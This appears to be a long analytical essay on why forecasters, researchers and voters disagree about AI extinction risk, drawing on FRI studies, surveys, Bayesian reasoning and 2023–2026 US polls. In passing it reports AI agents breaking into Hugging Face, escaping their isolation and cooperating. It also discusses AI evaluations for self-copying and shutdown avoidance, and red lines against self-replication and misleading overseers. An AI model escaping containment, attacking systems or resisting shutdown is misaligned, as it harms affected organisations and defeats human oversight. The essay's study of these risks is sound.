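Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. But the experts did worse on a question about green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected faster change in general, which would explain why they were closer on AI and further off on carbon removal. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and typical individuals in both did worse than a rule that predicts no change.

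FRI found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of long-run risk, so nobody can settle the argument about 2100 by comparing track records. The superforecasters should still worry somewhat more than they did in 2022 if their low estimates depended on slow AI progress.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI designed its next study partly to answer critics such as Alexander. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the study, had recommended many of these concerned participants.

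The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for the source of their disagreement. Moderators guided most calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, although critics had suspected the sceptics of not doing the reading.

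The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. FRI defined this as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
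| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

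The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each median moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting value. The sceptics' estimates rose only when measured by the median, as their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The arguments account for little of the fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the response of politicians and the public as their reason. One went from 60% to 30% partly because of a public statement by "most of the leading figures", presumably the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, which appeared the day before the project ended. The warning seems to have reassured at least this member that humanity would act.

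Misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement in participants' views. When FRI asked for the best arguments on each side, the concerned group listed much the same sceptical arguments as the sceptics did: killing everybody is hard, many things would have to go wrong, and the case is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could also explain why the concerned group feared rapid progress and careless companies. Most people on both sides were satisfied with their opponents, though a few complained of being misunderstood.

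The study shows that patience, payment and a moderator aren't enough to close the gap. It included only 22 people, selected because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often debate works in general.

### The questions that should have settled it

Participants and staff suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers might bring the groups' views closer together. Most would be answered by 2030. FRI collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened.

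One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid shutdown. A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and they could expect the answer to narrow that gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5%. Popular topics such as AI's effect on the economy would narrow it less.

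The groups also differed in what evidence would change their minds. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI would develop lethal technologies or visibly seek power. FRI gives a hypothetical example of a strong crux for each group, and the two need not be the same question. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of good news that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and without it her estimate would rise to 29.7%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance of bad news that would raise his estimate to 3.4%, and without it his estimate would fall to 0.4%.

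People with very low estimates of the risk also can't expect their estimates to change much. If a person is consistent, her present estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because her present estimate would then have to be above 0.1%.

The longer-term forecasts explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most mental work this century, and they gave fairly similar chances of terrible results within a thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans about four centuries earlier than the sceptics did. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived on most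 continents. Both starting points are reasonable, and eight weeks of discussion produced no way to choose between them.

*Why They Disagree* reached a similar result without recruiting participants. It compared optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast and traced each disagreement to its root. For existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Language models extracted these reasons from what guests said, so the method could miss motives that the speakers kept to themselves or didn't notice.

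The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the risk is low, gave values a larger role. In 2023 he recorded conversations about AI risk with several people who were more worried than he was. He remained unconvinced, and argued in his essay "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear" that much of the worry is about descendants who won't share our values. Since human descendants might not share them either, he saw no special reason to fear artificial ones. His argument is a good challenge to anyone whose main objection is that the future will be strange, but it does much less to answer someone who expects AI to kill people alive today.

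### What AI researchers know and believe

Most of FRI's sceptics were generalists, so AI researchers might have responded differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which humans could always turn off, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

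The clusters overlap more than their names suggest. Field found that 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still be worth some work.

Many respondents didn't know the terms used in AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

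That conclusion is doubtful. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come first. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was also weak (0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation. And FRI's sceptics learned the arguments well enough to repeat them without becoming much more worried.

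Field's survey directly tested whether reading changes beliefs. Each respondent read a randomly chosen extract from one of four texts: Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast "Situational Awareness", or a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents found Russell the most convincing, but no text changed beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal, so it could have detected only a fairly large effect. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

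### How good evidence can widen the gap

A failure to converge doesn't necessarily mean that somebody is being unreasonable, though people often take it that way. Suppose two people see evidence that is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't, so each should multiply their odds by three. Somebody at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or about 43%. Somebody at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 43. The table continues the example with further independent evidence of the same strength.

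| What they learn | Person who started at 20% | Person who started at 0.1% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.1% | 20 |
| One piece of evidence for the risk | 43% | 0.3% | 43 |
| Five pieces | 98% | 20% | 79 |
| Ten pieces | 99.99% | 98% | 2 |
| One piece of equal strength against the risk | 7.7% | 0.03% | 8 |

Evidence that AI is dangerous at first widens the gap between a worried person and a skeptic. Enough of it eventually brings them together, but both may give up on the conversation long before the tenth piece. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap at once, because the worried person's estimate of the risk has much further to fall.

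A third person doesn't change her estimate at all if she thinks the source would have said the same thing whether or not the risk was real. Partial distrust also has a large effect. Suppose a laboratory would report an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, which gives the factor of three. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratory would report alarm either way, those figures become 80% and 60%, and the factor falls to 1.33. Her estimate would then rise only from 20% to 25%.

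Distrust of a source can make the same message less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots tried to correct people's misconceptions. Warning people that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. The study didn't cover AI risk, but people who describe warnings or reassurances about that risk as marketing are also warning that the source is biased.

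Personal distrust probably mattered less in FRI's study, where most participants were satisfied with their opponents. But the two groups trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics thought such arguments had a poor forecasting record and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

### Kahan and the pull of the group

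Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has studied people who judge evidence by whether it fits their group's views. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues began with the "white-male effect", the finding that white men fear various risks less than women and minorities do. They proposed that people resist information that threatens the way of life their group values. Kahan has since argued that resisting it can make sense for an individual, because one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but he can lose his friends over an opinion they reject.

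Later experiments tried to produce the effect. When people read material linking the Zika virus to global warming, their reactions split along cultural lines, and the split reversed when the material linked the virus to illegal immigration. In another experiment, participants interpreted a table of numbers. Those who were good at mathematics did well when the table concerned a skin cream, but were more divided than the other participants when it concerned gun control. Kahan concluded that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their side, which is discouraging if it applies to public intellectuals. A later attempt to repeat the experiment found little evidence that mathematical skill made the bias worse, so this part of the theory is less secure.

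No published experiment seems to have tested Kahan's theory on extinction from AI. The nearest studies concern AI's economic or everyday effects, and they conflict. *What governs attitudes towards AI* surveyed 3,524 American adults and found that individualism and egalitarianism, two values central to Kahan's work, help explain attitudes to AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about who would gain and lose from AI already lined up with political preferences. But such surveys can't show that loyalty came first, because a dislike of big companies, for example, may lead people both to vote for the left and to distrust AI.

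In late 2024, however, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), that gave 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and jobs, or no statement. People who started out positive about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people who started out negative responded more to the optimistic one. The statements therefore reduced polarisation, whereas identity-protective cognition should have made people resist whatever their side disliked.

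However, Battiston and colleagues attributed the statements to fictitious politicians, so readers couldn't tell which answer their own side favored. They also ran the experiment almost two years before Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. Elite cues like that one, in which a trusted figure signals which position a side holds, may create the division that Kahan describes.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment planned for August to November 2026, asks people to reflect on different parts of their identity and then divide $100 among four organisations. Its policy questions cover inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, but not extinction. A direct test of group loyalty would give everyone the same warning about extinction and vary only whether Steve Bannon or Bernie Sanders delivered it.

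FRI found one sign of social influence among careful people. In both groups, a highly informative question was whether participants' own peers would become more or less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants trust their peers to notice new facts, though it could also be ordinary conformity, which would look the same from the outside.

### Can anything prove the pessimists wrong?

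Marc Andreessen asked people who fear AI what result would show that they were mistaken. He has a point if they take every harmless year to mean only that the danger hasn't arrived yet, because we can learn nothing about the world from a forecast that fits every possible observation.

The METR question is a partial answer. FRI's concerned participants said they would worry less if no evaluator had found those dangerous abilities by 2030, since AI would have progressed for several years without them. Both sides agreed on the date and the observation in advance. The sceptics' forecast for 2100 is no easier to test than the pessimists', because a single outcome can't refute any probability strictly between zero and one.

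A stricter form of the charge is harder to escape. Some people treat an AI's bad behaviour as confirmation of the danger and its good behaviour as meaningless, or as a clever disguise. They can't have it both ways, because of the same rule about averages that limits the sceptics:

present estimate = P(bad behaviour) × estimate after bad behaviour + P(good behaviour) × estimate after good behaviour

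Suppose somebody puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, is 90% sure that the next models will misbehave in tests, and would raise her estimate to 21% if they did. She must then lower it to 11% if they don't. The more confidently she expects misbehaviour, the less its appearance should raise her estimate, and the more its absence should lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained this rule to LessWrong's future readers in a 2007 essay, "Conservation of Expected Evidence". MIRI can consistently say that good behaviour in an ethics test is no evidence of safety only if it also accepts that bad behaviour in the same test is no evidence of danger.

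### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google and was worried about AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He was impressed by a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, and his own research also influenced him. He had been trying to design computers that worked more like brains and used less power, but he came to think that ordinary digital computers had a great advantage because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it almost immediately, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly and often badly.

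Yoshua Bengio had known the arguments about AI existential risk for years without acting on them. After ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from many decades to about five to twenty years. He has written that the danger was hard to accept because it threatened his sense that his work was good for the world, and that thinking of his children and grandchild helped him face it. His account resembles a first-hand description of identity-protective cognition, though he eventually overcame it.

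Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind most abruptly. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about nonsense questions he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, the model gave a date. About a year later he told an interviewer that his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He had not expected such fluent thought from a network in which signals pass in only one direction. He had already told engineers at Google in 2014 that he was terrified, mainly because machines might make human creativity look trivial. By the time of the interview, he had changed his view of how soon that could happen.

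Alex Turner moved the other way. His early research included a mathematical proof that, in many settings, the best strategy for reaching a goal tends to involve gaining power. People who fear AI often cited the proof, and he later regretted how they used it. It concerns perfect strategies, but training reinforces whatever habits happened to earn reward, which doesn't produce perfect pursuers of reward. By 2024 he was publicly arguing that many of the standard arguments for extinction risk were mistaken, though he still thought people could use AI to do great harm.

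Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter changed their minds after seeing machines do things they had thought were far off, and Turner changed his after finding a gap between his own theorem and real systems. None of them did so because he lost a debate. They learned these things directly, so they didn't have to trust an opponent. The three who became more worried mostly revised their views on the step about capability, where each new model provides evidence. Four famous cases can't show whether people more commonly become more worried or less.

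FRI's sceptics had asked for a demonstration instead of a theory, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to that. It made an abstract danger concrete for the activist who wrote in Common Dreams. Steven Pinker has since admitted that he misjudged how recklessly companies would release AI, but he hasn't accepted the case for extinction risk. Daniel Kokotajlo became more hopeful that summer, after employees of the AI companies signed their letter about slowing down.

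The break-in may have moved few sceptics because it was consistent with several theories. MIRI expects AI agents to break rules in pursuit of a task, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect badly secured software to fail. If both views made such an incident about equally likely, it gives little reason to favour one over the other. The incident also does not meet the standard in FRI's question about METR, because the agents escaped their isolation and worked together but did not show that they could survive a determined attempt to switch them off. FRI could learn how much the incident mattered by asking the same 22 people for new estimates.

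## Alliances across party lines and the opinions of voters

People who disagree about why AI is dangerous can still call for the same law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a rule without settling the reasons for it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain used to describe a UNESCO meeting where thinkers from opposed traditions said they agreed on a list of human rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

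Since 2025, opponents of rapid AI development have formed several alliances across party lines, mostly at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Voters in both parties share many of these opponents' worries, but by October 2026 Democrats were noticeably more worried than Republicans.

### Three attempts at common ground

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for doing so and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

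The extinction statement of May 2023 named one danger and proposed no remedy. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition and lists several dangers that might lead someone to support it, from lost jobs and lost dignity to threats to national security and extinction. The conditions for ending the prohibition also made it easier for people with different hopes to sign. Someone who never wants superintelligence can assume that scientists won't reach the required consensus, while someone who wants it in ten years can assume that they will. To keep these people together, the drafters left out who would enforce the prohibition, how to recognise a forbidden project, and whether America should stop if China carried on.

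They also didn't explain how to measure public support. In a poll the Future of Life Institute (2025) published three days earlier, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. The institute wants a prohibition, so its result is worth comparing with polls that other organizations worded.

The institute is also behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) summarises the declaration's aims as protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. A person can want all three without believing that superintelligence is possible. For example, someone who thinks chatbots are only autocomplete may still want companies held accountable for the harm their chatbots do.

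On 15 September 2026 the institute brought supporters of these aims to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. According to Scripps News, the speakers included Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, Republican congressman Chip Roy, teachers' union president Randi Weingarten and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Bannon said it would be hard to find two "harder partisans", and took their agreement as a sign of how much was at stake.

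| | Superintelligence statement | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Pro-Human Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One sentence and a preamble | Principles | Speeches in Washington |
| Common ground | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Human agency, dispersed power, accountable companies | Stronger safeguards |
| Who took part | Scientists, broadcasters, former officials, celebrities | Supporters of the institute's campaign | Politicians of both parties, a union leader, clergy |

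The institute chose whom to invite, so the list of speakers shows that alarmed people exist across American politics but not how common they are. Taking part also required very little commitment, because a senator could give a speech about human control without voting for anything, and nobody at the Assembly had to choose between Sanders's plan and Bannon's.

### A treaty or a quarantine

Sanders objects to a few billionaires making decisions about AI. He wants Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to The Straits Times, he compared this to the nuclear agreements that Ronald Reagan made with Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s. Bannon distrusts the AI companies and the Chinese government about equally. He wants Trump to shut China out of American AI by executive action, without waiting for Congress, before Washington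 turns to domestic rules.

Both plans might slow AI. Sanders's treaty would restrain American and Chinese laboratories together, while Bannon's quarantine would slow the Chinese ones first, and American companies could carry on until Trump acted against them.

This makes it harder for the alliance to win than its size suggests. Suppose Sanders ranks his treaty first, the present rules second and a quarantine third, Bannon ranks them in the reverse order, and a third politician likes the present rules best. Either proposal would lose two to one against the present rules, even though two of the three politicians want change. These rankings are guesses. If Bannon prefers the treaty to the present rules, the treaty would pass.

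At the Assembly, Sanders said that he would introduce a bill the following week with Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. He said it would pause advanced AI development immediately, until leading scientists have written safety rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. The permanent ban goes further than the 2025 statement, whose signatories accepted that a prohibition could end.

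Much would depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. Scripps News describes it as AI that outperforms humans across the board. The Straits Times adds that such a system operates beyond human control. Under the second definition, a company could build a machine far cleverer than any person and argue that the ban didn't apply because the machine was under control. Regulators would then have to decide whether people can control such a machine, the question that divides Eliezer Yudkowsky from his critics.

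To become law, the bill would need a majority in the House, usually sixty votes in the Senate, and the signature of President Trump, who has called the warnings a hoax. Congress could override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A treaty needs the president to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, while an executive order needs only the president. So Sanders and Bannon both need Trump's support, unless they can win a veto-proof majority in Congress. Casar was more hopeful, and said that supporters were "closer than ever to breaking the dam".

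### Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from the two countries had already found something they could agree on. In March 2024 a group that included Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

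- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

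The list describes what a machine does and doesn't mention who owns it. So a Chinese scientist could accept it without conceding that America should lead, and an American without trusting the Chinese government. The scientists also wanted governments to make developers register training runs above a certain size, which each country could do under its own laws.

An agreement among scientists doesn't bind any government or company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they came close to the red line on cyberattacks and may have crossed it, depending on what counts as serious harm. Nobody had agreed on what should happen next. The red lines are still useful to treaty negotiators because they show that experts on both sides can describe the danger in the same words.

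Yao also signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Bannon signed it too, although he would bar Chinese citizens such as Yao from American AI laboratories.

### Why the polls don't form a trend

Polls can show whether voters support the politicians at the Assembly, but only if readers check how the questions were worded. Three pollsters asked Americans about extinction in 2026 and got very different answers.

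| Pollster | When | What respondents agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | September | There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9 to 13 October | There is a high risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% |

The first figure comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) and covers 3,008 registered voters. The second comes from *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), and the third from *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026). A public that never changed its mind could have given all three answers, even though, in order, they seem to show that fear more than doubled over the summer and then almost halved. Someone who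 puts the risk at 10% would probably agree that it is a real possibility and deny that it is likely. She might or might not call it a "high risk", because a 10% chance is low for rain but very high for a plane crash.

The answer options in a poll can matter as much as the question. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. ABC and its partners asked about trust in the parties the same month, and about half of respondents said they trusted neither. Fox's result makes voters look divided into two camps, though many may trust neither party.

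Some changes to a poll question's wording hardly affect the answers. In April 2023 YouGov gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One had no arguments, one mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and one also mentioned their critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60% respectively. YouGov's questions about extinction produced less consistent answers. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned that the human race might end, but 46% were concerned that AI would end it and 66% that nuclear weapons would, even though anyone worried about extinction from one cause should also be worried about extinction in general. People seem to find extinction more alarming when they can picture how it would happen, so a poll that names AI as a cause will probably find more fear than one that doesn't.

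### Two questions that pollsters repeated

To measure a trend in opinion, pollsters have to ask the same kind of sample the same question more than once. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare. YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

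| Date | Concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 46% | 1,000 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

YouGov changed its questions for the second April poll after people complained that the earlier ones had primed respondents to think badly of AI. The result stayed the same, which makes the series more believable. The November figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the last two come from YouGov (2025). Concern rose between March and June 2025, as YouGov reports, but the rise of six points is barely more than chance could produce between two polls of about 1,000 people. Over the whole period, concern fell a little and then partly recovered. The polls don't show the steady growth in alarm that many commentators describe, at least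 up to the middle of 2025.

The same pollster found a clearer rise in general pessimism. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% in a poll of 1,099 people that YouGov (2026) finished on 2 April. Pessimism about AI can evidently grow without people becoming more afraid that it will kill them.

The best repeated question with results for each party comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and between 50% and 52% in every year since, according to *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Nearly all the change came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ended on 28 June 2026 (Pew Research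 Center, 2026), so it doesn't measure reactions to the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later.

Overall concern about AI stayed nearly flat between 2023 and 2025 because Republicans became less worried while Democrats became more worried. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%.

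Pew's question is about daily life, so respondents might have been thinking of deepfakes or rude chatbots. But early polls about humanity's survival also found Republicans at least as worried as Democrats. In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 adults whether AI could threaten the future of humanity, and about 70% of Trump's voters agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute that year, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The institute campaigns for AI safety, which might have inflated both figures, but it had no obvious reason to inflate the Republican one more.

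### Did Trump's attacks divide the parties?

Trump's attacks on the warnings were an elite cue that showed his followers where their side stood. Most people don't have time to study AI, tariffs or water policy, so they sensibly adopt the opinions of people they usually agree with.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how far voters follow a party leader in "Does Party Trump Ideology?" (2019). Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully tell some respondents that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics tended to follow him in either direction. If the same happens with AI, Republicans should have become less worried after mid-September 2026, when Trump called the warnings a hoax.

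That experiment didn't cover AI. The closest experiment on AI, by Battiston and colleagues, used fictitious politicians, whom participants had no reason to follow. The other way to look for the effect is to compare polls from before and after Trump's posts.

A gap had already opened on some questions. In December 2025 Balara (2025) reported that Democrats were keener than Republicans on a slower, more careful approach to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people in February and March what effect AI would have, and 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative one. Whether a gap of seven points is real depends on the number of people in each party. For shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

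1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans, that comes to 5.7 points, and the pollsters' adjustments to the sample would make it a little larger. The gap is probably real, but it could be quite small.

By March, YouGov had found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In April, 53% of Republicans told Fox they had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. In May, the Washington Times (2026) reported on an annual survey of companies' reputations, which found that Republicans and Democrats had viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that two years later Republicans liked them more and Democrats much less.

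The parties still agreed on other questions. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) called AI "relatively nonpartisan" in July, because about 85% of each party considered it at least somewhat risky for society. However, that figure combines people who are mildly uneasy with people who are terrified.

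The gaps between the parties were mostly wider after Trump's attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a poll that the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, ran as the midterm elections approached. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

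| When | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI could threaten humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | 60% | 70% |
| 2023 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 51% | 50% |
| February to March 2026 | AI will have a negative effect (Annenberg) | 45% | 38% |
| May to June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% |
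| *Mid-September 2026* | *Trump calls the warnings a hoax* | | |
| Autumn 2026 | AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% |
| October 2026 | AI is bad for society (ABC) | 63% | 47% |
| October 2026 | High risk of extinction (ABC) | 40% | 24% |

The Reuters row compares Biden voters with Trump voters, and only the two Pew rows repeat a question, so subtracting one gap from another doesn't measure Trump's influence. The direction of the gaps is better evidence than their size. A more frightening question usually raises the figures for both parties, and it would have to affect them very differently to turn a ten-point Republican lead into a sixteen-point Democratic one. Pew's repeated question also shows the Republican lead disappearing, so the reversal is probably real, and it was under way at least fifteen months before Trump said "hoax".

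The two questions about speed are the strongest evidence that his words had some effect. The questions are quite similar, and between June and the autumn the Republican figure falls by around fifteen points while the Democratic figure barely changes. But YouGov and AP-NORC recruit respondents differently, and much else happened in those months, including calls for a slowdown from executives whom many Republicans regard as liberals.

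Trump could also have influenced his voters without mentioning extinction. He returned to office in January 2025 with a policy of building AI quickly, and people often feel better about the country's direction when their own party is in charge. Democrats had reason to move in the opposite direction, because technology executives were gathering around a president they disliked. Either shift in opinion about AI would be political and would not depend on anyone's view of whether machines can be controlled.

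Republicans also hear conflicting messages. Trump tells them the danger is a hoax, while Bannon, Blackburn and Roy appear at an event about keeping humans in charge. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC story reprinted by The Pulse of NH, reports that 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. This gap is weaker evidence of a split over AI than it seems, because people who identify with his movement would probably approve of how he handled almost anything.

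ABC's other questions suggest that many Republicans disagree with Trump about AI. He strongly supports new data centres, but 58% of Republicans would oppose one in their own community. He also rejects new guardrails, while 54% of Republicans say the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. Among the risks for which ABC reports each party's figures, the widest gap concerns economic inequality. Two-thirds of Democrats see a high risk that AI will increase it, compared with 36% of Republicans. The parties argued about inequality long before ChatGPT, and it seems to divide them over AI more than extinction does.

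All these polls predate the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Asking ABC's extinction question again now that the campaign is over would help show whether Republicans were giving a settled opinion or supporting their side in an election year.

### What voters would give up

Large majorities want the government to do more about AI. In the spring YouGov poll, 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Sanders, Bannon and Dario Amodei could all quote that figure, since it doesn't specify what control would require.

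Support for caution weakens when a question mentions what America might lose by it. In Fox's December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Politico asked in September whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and respondents were split, even though 63% had said AI might destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially concerned about keeping America's lead. Politico's question is closer to the choice a president would face, because Fox's let people choose caution without saying that America would lose anything by it.

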